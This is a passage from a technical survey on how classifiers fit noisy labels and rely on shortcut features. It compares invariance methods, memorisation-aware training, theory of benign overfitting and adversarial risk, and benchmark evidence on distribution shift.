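On Colored MNIST, Qiao and Low compared ordinary training with methods built for invariance, which try to learn only the features that predict the label equally well in several environments. An environment is a part of the training data from one source. The colour matched the class for 90% of the digits in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test set.

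Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty when rescaling the classifier's scores would reduce the loss in some environment. V-REx penalises differences in average loss between environments. Both can resist memorisation, because a memorised example lowers the loss only in its own environment. With a typical penalty strength of 100, V-REx pushes an environment's loss up once it is more than 0.005 below the average. The table gives test accuracy after 5,000 training steps and the share of wrong training labels the networks had fitted by then.

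| Flipped labels | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, IRM | Accuracy, V-REx | Wrong labels fitted, ordinary | Wrong labels fitted, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 96.7% | – | – |
| 5% | 89.2% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 27% | 17% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 86.5% | 84.1% | 32% | 17% |
| 15% | 63.1% | 76.6% | 82.3% | 54% | 32% |
| 25% | 39.5% | 73.2% | 57.8% | 75% | 27% |

Ordinary training lost 19 points at 10% noise even though the networks had fitted less than a third of the wrong labels, so the harm does not require fitting all of them. When Qiao and Low trained networks for 20,000 steps at 25% noise, those trained the ordinary way eventually memorised the wrong labels, while those trained with IRM or V-REx mostly did not.

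Colour may matter more here than the theorem suggests. According to Qiao and Low, colour alone gives 85% accuracy on the training data. If that is measured against the recorded labels at every noise level, colour disagrees with 15% of them, while the digit's shape disagrees with a share η, the noise rate. Above 15% noise, colour would then predict the training labels better than shape does, which would explain the classifier's reliance on colour without any argument about norms. It would also explain why ordinary training at 25% noise gives less than 50% accuracy, which is worse than guessing.

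### Photographs of birds and faces

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Waterbirds contains photographed birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and about 95% of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, which the classifier sorts into blond and not blond. Only 1% of the training images show blond men, so gender is a shortcut. Qiao and Low fine-tuned networks that others had pretrained on ImageNet, drew equally from the four combinations of label and shortcut feature during training, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination where the classifier does worst.

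| Dataset | Flipped labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0% | 86.7% | 91.9% |
| Waterbirds | 10% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Waterbirds | 25% | 48.8% | 50.3% |
| CelebA | 0% | 88.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 10% | 63.1% | 67.2% |
| CelebA | 25% | 50.2% | 52.3% |

In ordinary training with 10% noise, worst-group accuracy fell by 25 points on both datasets, but average accuracy fell by 28 and 26 points, so the gap between the two measures narrowed. This is not strong support for the theorem, because the minority groups should have lost more than the others if noise had mainly strengthened the shortcut. In a variant where the training method did not know the groups, both measures fell by 17 points on Waterbirds, while on CelebA the average fell by 16 points and the worst group by only 6.

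The size of the drop is also hard to explain. At 25% noise, three quarters of the labels are still correct, yet the networks do no better than guessing on a two-class task. Neither the count nor the small model predicts this for a pretrained network that reaches 92% on clean labels. Something in the training or model selection may have made these runs unusually sensitive to label noise.

The methods built for invariance did not reliably help. At 10% noise, none of them beat ordinary training on CelebA, and on Waterbirds the best was ahead by only half a point, within the error. V-REx was ahead by 2 points on Waterbirds and 4.5 on CelebA when the groups were unknown, but at 25% noise it was 5 points behind on CelebA. Results on online comments were similar.

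Qiao and Low suggest several reasons why the advantage on coloured digits disappeared:

- **Less memorisation.** Pretrained networks need fewer steps to learn a task, and early stopping ends training before they memorise much. In the version of Waterbirds with unknown groups, ordinary training fitted 28% of the wrong labels at 10% noise and IRM fitted 27%, so IRM had almost nothing to prevent.
- **Harder shortcuts.** A person's gender may be harder to recognise than blond hair, in which case the left side of the norm condition could be small or negative.
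- **Similar environments.** With unknown groups, the strength of the shortcut differed by less than two percentage points between the two training environments, compared with ten on the coloured digits. Invariance methods need such differences to identify the shortcut.

The memorisation explanation fits the lack of difference between methods, but it makes the 25-point drop in accuracy more puzzling. If the networks memorised so few wrong labels, memorisation is unlikely to have caused such a large drop.

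### The same failure with correct labels

Classifiers can rely on shortcuts even without added label noise. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* showed this in 2020 on the same two datasets. It reports experiments that gave each group the same total weight in the loss, to stop the majority from dominating. On CelebA, the smallest network did not fit the training data perfectly and had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to reach zero training error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best model with zero training error had 42.4%. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

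A simulation in the same paper shows how a weak signal can take the place of wrong labels. It has 3,000 examples and a shortcut that agrees with the class 90% of the time. The signal consists of 100 features so noisy that even the best classifier using them misclassifies about 16% of examples. By the count used above, a classifier that relies on the signal has to memorise about 480 examples, while one that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only 300. Large models relied on the shortcut, and their worst-group error levelled off at around 55%. Increasing model size no longer did harm when the experimenters removed the shortcut or made the groups equally large. Qiao and Low treat a noisy signal as a form of label noise, and the two have the same effect on the number of examples to memorise.

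*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* points out that Waterbirds also contains some mislabelled photographs of its own, so results on it always involve some label noise. A theoretical analysis can exclude that noise. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) study a linear classifier trained on entirely correct labels. Each input has one signal feature, one shortcut feature that is larger by a factor c, and d nuisance features, which they call example-specific.

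In the paper's illustration, the shortcut agrees with the class on 90% of the training examples and c is 5. Without nuisance features, the classifier learns the shortcut first, because it is larger, and gets the majority right. The minority examples still have a high loss, so training continues and gradually moves the weight to the signal, until the classifier is right on both groups. With nuisance features, the classifier can memorise the minority examples instead. The training loss then goes to zero before the classifier has learned to rely on the signal, and it fails on new minority examples.

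Their Theorem 2.2 describes both outcomes in the limit of many examples and a vanishing penalty on the weights. The classifier relies on the signal when there are no nuisance features. When there are, its prediction on any new input follows the shortcut if d is much larger than log n and c is much larger than σ√(d/m), where m is the number of majority examples.

These conditions are too weak to ensure that the classifier relies on the shortcut. With a million examples, 100,000 of them in the minority, and d = 1,000, c = 5 and σ = 1, both conditions hold easily. But a classifier cannot use a thousand features to memorise 100,000 unrelated examples, so it has to use the signal. The outcome depends on how easily the classifier can memorise. In the small model with the paper's values of c and γ, the shortcut outweighs the signal only if λ exceeds about 0.47, which means that the total variance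 of the nuisance features has to be about half the number of examples. The illustrated effect is real, but it requires far more capacity for memorisation than the theorem states.

### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues turn this account into a training method, which they call memorisation-aware training. A network that has memorised an example predicts it correctly only if the example was in its training data. Predictions on held-out examples therefore reveal what the network has actually learned, and the method uses them to redirect training:

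1. Train two auxiliary networks on random halves of the data, in a way that encourages them to use shortcuts.
2. For each example, take the prediction of the network that did not train on it, and convert this into calibrated class probabilities.
3. Train the final classifier with the logarithms of these probabilities added to its scores in the loss.

If the held-out probability of the recorded label is 0.9, the shortcut already accounts for the label and the new classifier has little left to learn from the example. If it is 0.1, the example's gradient with respect to the classifier's scores is initially nine times as large. Training therefore focuses mostly on minority examples, and the classifier has to learn features that explain them.

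This method used group labels only to choose between trained models. It raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA, and by 5 to 7 points on two text datasets. On Waterbirds, however, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.4%, and two earlier methods had slightly better worst-group accuracy.

Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much each training example's presence affects the prediction on that same example. Under ordinary training, these self-influence scores were higher for minority groups on Waterbirds, as expected if the network memorises them. Memorisation-aware training made the scores lower and more even. These results are direct evidence that trained networks fit minority examples as exceptions, though the scores come from an approximation rather than from retraining without each example.

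Wrong labels are a problem for any method of this type, because the label of a mislabelled majority example also disagrees with the held-out prediction. If 10% of the Waterbirds training labels were flipped at random, about 456 majority examples would have labels that don't match their backgrounds, compared with 216 correctly labelled minority examples. About two thirds of the examples the method emphasises would then be mislabelled.

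Other ways of finding minority examples face the same ambiguity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves for an idealised wide network that the shortcut dominates early training if β_s(2γ − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the signal. During that period, every minority example has a higher expected loss than every majority example, however clear its signal. A loss-based score therefore ranks minority examples as hard, and would rank mislabelled ones as hard too. Random label flips should multiply both sides of the inequality by 1 − 2η, so they would not change which feature the network learns first.

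Fazla and Hashemi score the difficulty of the two kinds of feature separately and train on a selected 10% of Waterbirds, which raises worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over ordinary training. The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) perturbs each training image after the network has fitted them all, and records whether the prediction changes. Rebalancing the data using the groups this identifies raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

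Ordinary training on Waterbirds scores 57.3% in one of these papers, 66.4% or 72.6% in Bayat and colleagues' experiments, and 86.7% in Qiao and Low's. The score depends on how the experimenters sample the groups and choose the final model, and these choices affect it about as much as 10% label noise did.

### Interpolation with any positive margin

The arguments so far depend on training that favours short weight vectors. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result, again with correct labels. In some settings, every method that fits the training data with a positive margin relies on the shortcut.

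Their data come from two environments. An input of class y is yμ_c + yθμ_s plus Gaussian noise, where μ_c is the direction of the signal, μ_s that of the shortcut, and θ the strength of the shortcut in that environment. In the first environment θ is 1. The robust error is the highest error over all values of θ between −1 and 1, so it includes test data in which the shortcut points the wrong way. For any training sets of more than 65 examples per environment and any small required margin, there are settings in which each of these statements holds with a probability of at least 99%:

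- A two-stage method that does not interpolate has a robust error below any chosen target.
- A simple average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, interpolates the data.
- Every classifier that fits the data with the required margin has a robust error of at least 50%.

The last statement holds because the signal and the shortcut have random directions in a space with very many dimensions. A learner can get information about these directions only from the training inputs, so any useful weight vector is in effect a weighted sum of those inputs. To fit the first environment with a margin, this sum must include enough of that environment's examples, each of which contains the shortcut at full strength. A classifier that interpolates using the signal alone exists, but no method can find it from the data.

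The result depends on the setting Wald and colleagues chose. The shortcut has to be sufficiently stronger than the signal, and the number of features has to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. The shortcut also must not be too strongly reversed in the second environment, because the two environments could then cancel it out.

Their two-stage method avoids the problem by limiting what it fits at the end:

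1. On half of the data, compute a separate weight vector for each environment, by averaging the inputs multiplied by their labels.
2. On the other half, combine the two vectors with two coefficients, chosen so that positive examples get the same average score in both environments.

Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and −½ in the second. Coefficients of ½ for the first vector and 1 for the second cancel the shortcut, since ½ · 1 + 1 · (−½) = 0, while the signal in the two vectors adds together. The second stage fits only these two coefficients, so it cannot memorise anything. The method requires a record of which environment each example came from, and the strength of the shortcut must differ between environments.

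In simulations with 800 and 100 examples, IRM, V-REx and similar methods improved on ordinary training when there were few features. Once there were enough features to fit every training label, their robust accuracy fell back towards that of ordinary training, and only the two-stage method stayed robust. On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network and added a penalty for missing more waterbirds on one background than on the other. The penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the training error reached zero. In the two-stage method, it reduced the gap between backgrounds by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. Fitting every label cannot explain Qiao and Low's results on photographs, however, because their networks were far from doing so.

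A classifier can fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still be accurate on the minority group. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, study a loss that multiplies each example's score by a factor proportional to the size of its group, so a minority example needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. They prove that a linear classifier trained with this loss can fit every label, even when a small constant share are flipped, while its worst-group error approaches that share, the lowest error possible on equally noisy test data.

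They also prove that adding a fixed number to the scores, instead of multiplying them, can fail when the groups are very unequal and the shortcut is strong. A fixed addition matters less as the weights grow during training. Memorisation-aware training, the method of Bayat and colleagues, also adds fixed numbers. Bayat and colleagues show in a small experiment that shifting the scores changes the classifier that training finally reaches, but that shift grows with the weights. The benefit of memorisation-aware training may therefore depend on stopping early, as the method does.

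The positive result of Behnia and colleagues requires group labels during training, a signal at least as strong as the shortcut, and more than a constant times n² log n features. The theorem of Wald and colleagues applies when the shortcut is stronger than the signal by a sufficient factor, so the two results do not contradict each other. Neither covers a shortcut only slightly stronger than the signal.

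## Which changes in the test data do harm, and whether more data help

Shifts of the same size in the test data can do serious harm or almost none to a classifier that has fitted wrong labels, depending on their direction. In the small model with 1,000 examples, 100,000 nuisance features, a strong signal (μ = 100) and one label in ten flipped, an aligned shift of c standard deviations per nuisance feature lowers the margin by about 15c. At c = 0.05 that is about 0.75, enough to change the prediction for a typical example. If the signs of the moves are random, most of their effects cancel, and a shift of the same size changes the margin by only about 0.003.

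Shifting the nuisance features by c standard deviations, each in a random direction, changes the score by about c times the variation these features already cause on ordinary test data. Here that variation is 0.06 and the signal contributes 0.79, so a random shift has little effect unless it is at least several standard deviations.

A shift can do harm even if it is only partly aligned with the weights. If a share q of the features move against their weights and the rest move with them, the margin falls by about 15c(2q − 1). At c = 1, a shift does harm if 52.6% of the features move the wrong way. But with 100,000 random signs, the share typically differs from 50% by only 0.16 percentage points, so chance alone will not produce 52.6%.

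A shift therefore does harm only if something connects it to the weights. Weights that come from random label errors are random, because they depend on which photographs happened to get a wrong label. Nothing makes a new camera or a different season shift the features against those weights. An attacker who knows the weights can do so deliberately. A natural shift can also go against weights that reflect a regularity in the training data, such as a shortcut.

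### Why the aligned effect grows with the training set

With a strong signal, the squared nuisance norm is about 4η(1 − η)n/(kσ²). The weights are spread over all k features roughly like Gaussian numbers, so their absolute values add up to ‖u‖₁ ≈ √(2k/π) · ‖u‖. An aligned shift of c standard deviations per feature therefore lowers the margin by

cσ‖u‖₁ ≈ c · √(8η(1 − η)n/π).

The effect grows as √n because each mislabelled example adds about the same amount to the squared length of u, while the signal's contribution stays near 1 − 2η. With correct labels, the nuisance features contribute less to fitting each example as n grows, and their total weight shrinks as 1/√n.

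The table gives the aligned shift, in standard deviations per feature, that cancels the signal's contribution for the minimum-norm interpolator. These values include the correction for overlaps between examples.

| Training examples, n | Shift needed, 10% wrong labels | Shift needed, no wrong labels | Ordinary test error, 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.3 | negligible |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 4.0 | negligible |
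| 10,000 | 0.016 | 13 | 0.003% |
| 50,000 | 0.005 | 40 | 9% |

The formula no longer contains k, the number of nuisance features, so adding more of them does not protect against an aligned shift of a given size per feature.

When the signal is weak, more data help at first even with wrong labels, because the classifier is still learning the signal. The tolerance for aligned shifts rises until about n = kσ²/(2μ²√(η(1 − η))) and then falls. With 10% wrong labels, it peaks at about 17 examples for μ = 100 and 1,700 for μ = 10.

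### Changes chosen by an adversary

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier fail. In the numerical example with 1,000 examples, the shortest change that flips the classifier's prediction on a typical test example has a length of about 13, while the input has a length of about 330. If all the training labels are correct, the shortest such change has a length of about 100.

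For regression, Hao and Zhang show in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) that a model can overfit benignly on ordinary test data and still be vulnerable to such changes. The small model suggests why. Benign overfitting in regression requires λ = kσ²/(nμ²) to go to zero. The squared nuisance norm is about 4η(1 − η)/(λμ²), so for a fixed signal strength μ it grows without limit as λ shrinks. A perturbation of any fixed length can then eventually change the prediction by an arbitrarily large amount.

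Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, show that linear classifiers trained on adversarially perturbed inputs can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible error on both ordinary and perturbed test data, if the perturbations are moderate. This more favourable result is compatible with the earlier one because the two concern different training methods and perturbation sizes. A perturbation much shorter than 13 also does almost no harm in the small model.

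Both results are for linear models. A more general argument uses only the fact that an interpolating classifier gives the wrong answer at every mislabelled training point. An adversary can cause an error on any test input of the same true class within distance ρ of such a point by moving the input there. The adversarial risk at distance ρ is the share of test inputs that an adversary can move by at most ρ so that the classifier gives them a label other than their original true one.

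Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues first proved this as a theorem in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (2021). They assumed that much of the data lies in a limited number of small balls, each with a reasonable share of the data and only one true class. With enough examples, every ball contains at least one mislabelled example, so every input in the balls is vulnerable.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed these assumptions. Choose any bounded region that holds a share p of the data, and let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it. Labels flip independently at rate η. If the training set has at least

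(8N/(pη)) · log(2N/δ)

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial risk of at least p/4. For a region that holds all the data and needs 1,000 balls, with 10% wrong labels and δ = 0.05, this takes about 850,000 examples and guarantees a risk of 25%.

For images, the law requires far too many examples. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixel values. If an adversary may change each value by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, covering the space of all possible images takes 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Real digits occupy a much smaller region, but Paleka and Sanyal show that this alone does not explain the experiments. In the 2021 results on CIFAR-10, with 70% of the labels wrong, adversarial error reached 80% at a perturbation size of 0.001. With 10% wrong, it reached 80% at 0.004. The law would fit this pattern only if the images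 varied in fewer than two dimensions.

No theorem about all interpolating classifiers can close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal construct a distribution on a sphere in d dimensions for which some classifier fits 1.01^d noisy examples and is still almost perfectly robust. At the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, d = 3,072, that is about 19 trillion examples. The classifier gives wrong answers only in a tiny region around each mislabelled point.

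Trained classifiers are more vulnerable because they cannot isolate their mistakes in this way. In the small model, the nearest mislabelled example is typically about 450 away from a test input, but a change of length 13 is enough, because a linear classifier applies the weights it used for memorising to every input. Paleka and Sanyal give a two-dimensional example in which the data lie on a line and the classifier can fit a wrong label only by also mislabelling a wide strip just above the line, which makes every point below the strip vulnerable to a small upward move. They suspect that neural networks have a similar bias and conjecture that, for small networks, a number of examples polynomial in the dimension is enough to guarantee the harm.

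For arbitrary interpolating classifiers, random label flips are almost as harmful as errors placed by an adversary. Random flips cause at least half the adversarial risk of the worst placement if the allowed perturbation is twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

Human labelling errors seem to do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each label was the majority vote of three annotators. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. On both datasets, networks that fitted the human errors were more robust than networks that fitted the same share of random errors. On CIFAR-10, they were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels.

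They attribute this to people mislabelling unusual images, which have few test images near them. They prove that this can make a large difference in an artificial distribution where half the data fall into a few common types and the other half into many rare ones. Consistent with this, the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a model does on an example when it is left out of training. But human errors also follow patterns, and a network can fit a consistent confusion between two classes partly with a general rule. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but under either one, random flips make a model more vulnerable than ordinary annotation errors do.

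### Changes in variance

Blurring a photograph or adding random grain changes how much the features vary, without targeting any classifier's weights. In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) worked out when such a change helps or harms a linear regression fitted to noisy labels. They assume that the training and test inputs both have mean zero and vary along the same directions. The variance along direction i is vᵢ in training and v′ᵢ in testing. These assumptions exclude the aligned shifts described above.

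As in the theory of benign overfitting, the first j directions have high variance and the remainder consists of many directions with low variance. Up to constant factors, fitted label noise then adds

(noise variance) · [ (1/n) · Σ_{i≤j} v′ᵢ/vᵢ + n · Σ_{i>j} v′ᵢvᵢ / (Σ_{i>j} vᵢ)² ]

to the squared error on the test data. The ratio v′ᵢ/vᵢ determines how much each direction's share of the error changes. If the test data multiply all high variances by α and all low ones by β, the bracket becomes

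α · j/n + β · n/R_j,

where R_j is the effective number of low-variance directions. With α = β = 1, this is the earlier result for unchanged test data.

When α and β have opposite effects, the outcome can depend on the number of features. With one signal direction, 1,000 examples and 100,000 nuisance features, the two terms are 0.001 and 0.01. Doubling the signal's variance and halving that of the nuisance features reduces their sum from 0.011 to 0.007, so the shift helps. With 10,000,000 nuisance features, the second term is only 0.0001, and the same shift does harm because it nearly doubles the sum. Mallinar and colleagues call these two situations mild and severe overparameterisation, and found the same change from benefit to harm in simulations.

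On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, linear interpolators were more accurate on blurred images than on the original test images. Blur removes fine detail, which lies mostly in the low-variance directions. Random pixel noise adds variance in those directions, and it lowered accuracy. Even where the labels are correct, a linear rule explains much of the labelling of photographs poorly, and the unexplained part acts like label noise. Blur helps by removing detail that the classifiers had used to fit this part.

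Applying blur and noise together still helped in the severely overparameterised case, with 500 training images, but did harm in the mildly overparameterised one, with 2,000. These sizes follow from the paper's own definition, though its text swaps the two numbers.

Neural networks followed this pattern only when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. Mallinar and colleagues trained three-layer networks to an almost perfect fit on artificial data. With more dimensions than examples, the shifts predicted to be beneficial reduced the error and those predicted to be harmful raised it. With fewer dimensions than examples, both kinds raised the error, although the supposedly beneficial shifts raised it less. Changing the width of the networks did not change these patterns.

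ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 behaved like the second group, as expected with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. So blur does not help an image network with millions of parameters the way it helped the linear classifiers. The linear theory still ranks the two kinds of change correctly, but it does not predict that blurred images will be easier to classify than the originals.

In the linear theory, increased variance does less harm to a classifier with more nuisance features, because the second term shrinks as R_j grows. In the small model, the nuisance features would have to vary about thirteen times as much as in training before the error reached 16%, whereas an aligned shift of 0.05 standard deviations per feature raises the error above that level.

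### Whether more data help

In simulations, Sanyal and colleagues found that training on a larger noisy dataset lowers out-of-distribution accuracy, while Qiao and Low found that it reduces errors in every group, including the minority on which the shortcut fails. The simulations differ mainly in what happens to the test data as the training set grows.

Sanyal and colleagues derived each shift from the classifier's own weights, so classifiers trained on different amounts of data were also tested on different data. Each test set was the worst possible for its classifier at the same shift per feature. Larger training sets with noisy labels gave lower out-of-distribution accuracy at every penalty strength the researchers tried. With correct labels, more data helped, even though they derived the shifts in the same way. The small model predicts both results.

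It also predicts what would happen if the shift stayed fixed as the training set grew. Suppose the shift opposes the weights of a classifier trained on 1,000 examples, and a second classifier trains on those examples and 9,000 more. The second also has to fit the original wrong labels, so the shift lowers its margin by about 15c, the same amount as for the first. A new shift built to oppose the second classifier's weights would lower its margin by about 50c. If the second classifier had trained on 10,000 entirely different examples, the old shift would be nearly random relative to its weights and would have hardly any effect.

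In the simulation by Qiao and Low, the minority test examples come from the same distribution whatever the classifier. More training data make the minority harder to memorise, as their theorem describes, and this favours a classifier that uses the signal.

Both results appear in one model if we add a shortcut, as in the calculation for minority groups above. The table uses k = 100,000, σ = 1, μ = 30, a shortcut that agrees with the class on 99% of examples, and 10% wrong labels. The last column gives the size of the aligned shift, in standard deviations per nuisance feature, that reduces the margin of a typical majority example to zero.

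| Training examples, n | Error on the minority, no shift | Aligned shift needed on the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 11% | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.049 |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 0.029 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.016 |
| 30,000 | 4% | 0.008 |

As the training set grows from 300 to 3,000 examples, the same classifier gets better on the minority but becomes easier to disrupt with an aligned shift. Beyond about 10,000 examples, the minority error also rises again, because the number of nuisance features is fixed while the number of wrong labels to memorise grows. This rise does not contradict Qiao and Low's results, because a classifier that stopped interpolating at that point would avoid this part of the harm, and theirs has a small penalty on its weights and only 3,000 nuisance features.

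Adding more noisy training data is therefore a risk when someone can adapt the test inputs to the classifier. For a natural shift, such as a new hospital using different scanners, the comparison by Qiao and Low is more relevant, because the shift does not depend on the model's weights. Sanyal and colleagues present the harm from larger datasets as a general concern, but they varied the amount of training data only in their simulation.

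### How common harmful shifts are

The straight lines Miller and colleagues found across thousands of models suggest that natural shifts rarely oppose what a classifier has learned. Several groups have since argued that those lines hide failures, because of either the models researchers compare or the data they test them on.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that the choice of models can hide an inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. They took ten networks that others had pretrained on tissue slides and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on slides from a new hospital. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and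 kept only the versions trained for ten passes, because the networks differed more from one another than versions of the same network did. They also found inverse relations on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, whose designers deliberately weakened the link between bird and background in the test set.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then used a procedure called OODSelect to search the test set for the subset of a given size where higher in-distribution accuracy best predicted lower accuracy on the subset. They checked each subset on models that the search had not used. The table gives the largest subsets for which the correlation between the two accuracies was −0.3 or below.

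| Out-of-distribution test data | Examples in the full set | Largest subset with an inverse relation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 41% |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 27% |
| Objects in another photo collection | 2,656 | 30% |
| Wildlife at another camera location | 6,122 | 25% |
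| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.60 on the selected 77% of the test set, but the other 23% raised it to 0.86 over the full set. Negative correlations also appeared when the subsets were found with one family of networks and checked with another. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets of the test data and was near zero on the examples that models misclassified most often.

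These percentages do not measure how often harmful shifts occur, because the search is designed to leave out examples on which better models do better, and nobody would encounter the selected subset as a separate test set. Wrong test labels could also make better models score worse on the subset, since a better model is more likely to predict the true class of a mislabelled example, which counts as an error. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the near-zero correlation on the most frequently misclassified examples rules out general difficulty, including uniform label noise, as the explanation. But the search could still select mislabelled examples and combine them with correctly labelled ones on which all models do about equally well.

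One of their results is evidence against label errors being the main cause. Vision-language models not trained for these tasks still showed positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, on the selected subsets. This suggests that the failures come largely from what models learn from their particular training data. The selected X-rays also differed from the rest in patients' sex and race, in the presence of support devices, and in how often they showed certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs. Most datasets lack such information, and automatically generated descriptions of the subsets were unreliable.

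The dispute also concerns what a benchmark should contain. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* proposes, as a condition for an informative test, that the spurious correlations reverse in the new data or become much weaker relative to their noise. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a criterion. If a shift can reliably expose reliance on spurious features, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not be strongly positively correlated. In most leading benchmarks they are, so a model that relies on shortcuts can score well. The 2026 conference version recommends looking for natural interventions that break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

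This criterion identifies tests that can detect reliance on shortcuts, but not how often a deployed classifier will encounter such shifts. A benchmark with a rising line may be badly designed for detecting that reliance, or it may accurately represent a world in which the shortcut usually still works. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that even then, an average can hide harm to a particular group of patients or users. This is a good reason to examine subgroups, but it is not evidence that the average is misleading for everyone else.

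None of these benchmark studies varied the number of wrong training labels, so they show failures from spurious features in general, not from memorised noise. Qiao and Low varied it on four datasets whose test photographs differed from the training photographs in source or style. Raising the share of wrong labels from 10% to 25% lowered accuracy by 8, 4, 7 and 1 percentage points under a training method that gives more weight to the environments where the model does worst. Part of this loss would probably occur on familiar data too, because a model learns less from noisier labels. Even with heavy label noise, the losses on these natural shifts were far smaller than the collapse that a shift aligned with the weights causes in the simulations.

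## Where trained neural networks store wrong labels

A neural network computes its own features, layer by layer, so it could fit a wrong label in ways that a linear model, with its fixed list of features, cannot. Suppose a network has learned to answer "camel" for the brown cow in the meadow. It may have done so in one or more of these ways:

- It relies on an irrelevant part of the photograph, such as the fence post.
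- It stores the exception in particular neurons or layers, apart from those that recognise cows.
- It recognises the cow as usual and builds the answer "camel" on top of that result.

In the linear model, using irrelevant inputs to memorise wrong labels always means storing those labels in separate weights, because the weights on nuisance features only serve to memorise. A linear model also has no intermediate results for memorisation to build on. In networks, whether memorisation uses irrelevant inputs, whether it has its own weights, and whether it builds on intermediate results each need a separate test.

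### Irrelevant parts of the input

Bombari and Mondelli (2024) showed in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, using correctly labelled data, that networks memorise through irrelevant inputs. They surrounded each training picture with its own border of random noise, trained networks on the framed pictures, and then tested them on the borders alone. The networks still gave the missing picture's label more often than chance. This happened in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets, and the effect weakened as the training set grew and test accuracy rose.

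Their theory covers two kinds of model whose features are non-linear functions of the input but stay fixed during training. Let f be the model trained on all the data and f₋ the model trained without one particular example, whose label is y. For a new input that shares only the irrelevant part of that example,

f(new input) ≈ f₋(new input) + γ · (y − f₋(example)).

The bracket is the correction needed to fit the example, and γ is the fraction of it that carries over to the new input. γ depends on the activation function and on α, the share of the input that is irrelevant. In the model that approximates a very wide network, γ is α² for one activation function that Bombari and Mondelli tested and α⁸ for another. If half the input is irrelevant, 25% of the correction carries over with the first function and 0.4% with the second.

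Bombari and Mondelli did not flip any labels, but γ does not depend on the labels, so the formula also applies to wrong ones. If the other examples already give the left-out example a score of 0.8 towards its true class, fitting the correct label requires a correction of 0.2, and fitting the opposite label requires 1.8. The wrong label therefore changes the model's response to the irrelevant part nine times as much. The small linear model has almost the same imbalance, so this part of the explanation does not require the model to be linear in its inputs.

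Irrelevant inputs can also keep a network from learning the rule. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (October 2026), Zhang and Liu trained networks with one hidden layer on correctly labelled artificial data. Only 80 of the 3,124 inputs carried information about the label. For the hardest half of the examples, the simpler relations among those 80 inputs did not predict the label, so a network had to learn a more complex one. The table gives the accuracy on new examples of this kind for three variants of gradient descent.

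| Treatment of the irrelevant inputs | Momentum SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Present in training, blank in testing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Present throughout, but with fixed first-layer weights | 71% | 68% | 69% |
| Blank in training, present in testing | 77% | 70% | 71% |
| Blank throughout | 83% | 80% | 73% |

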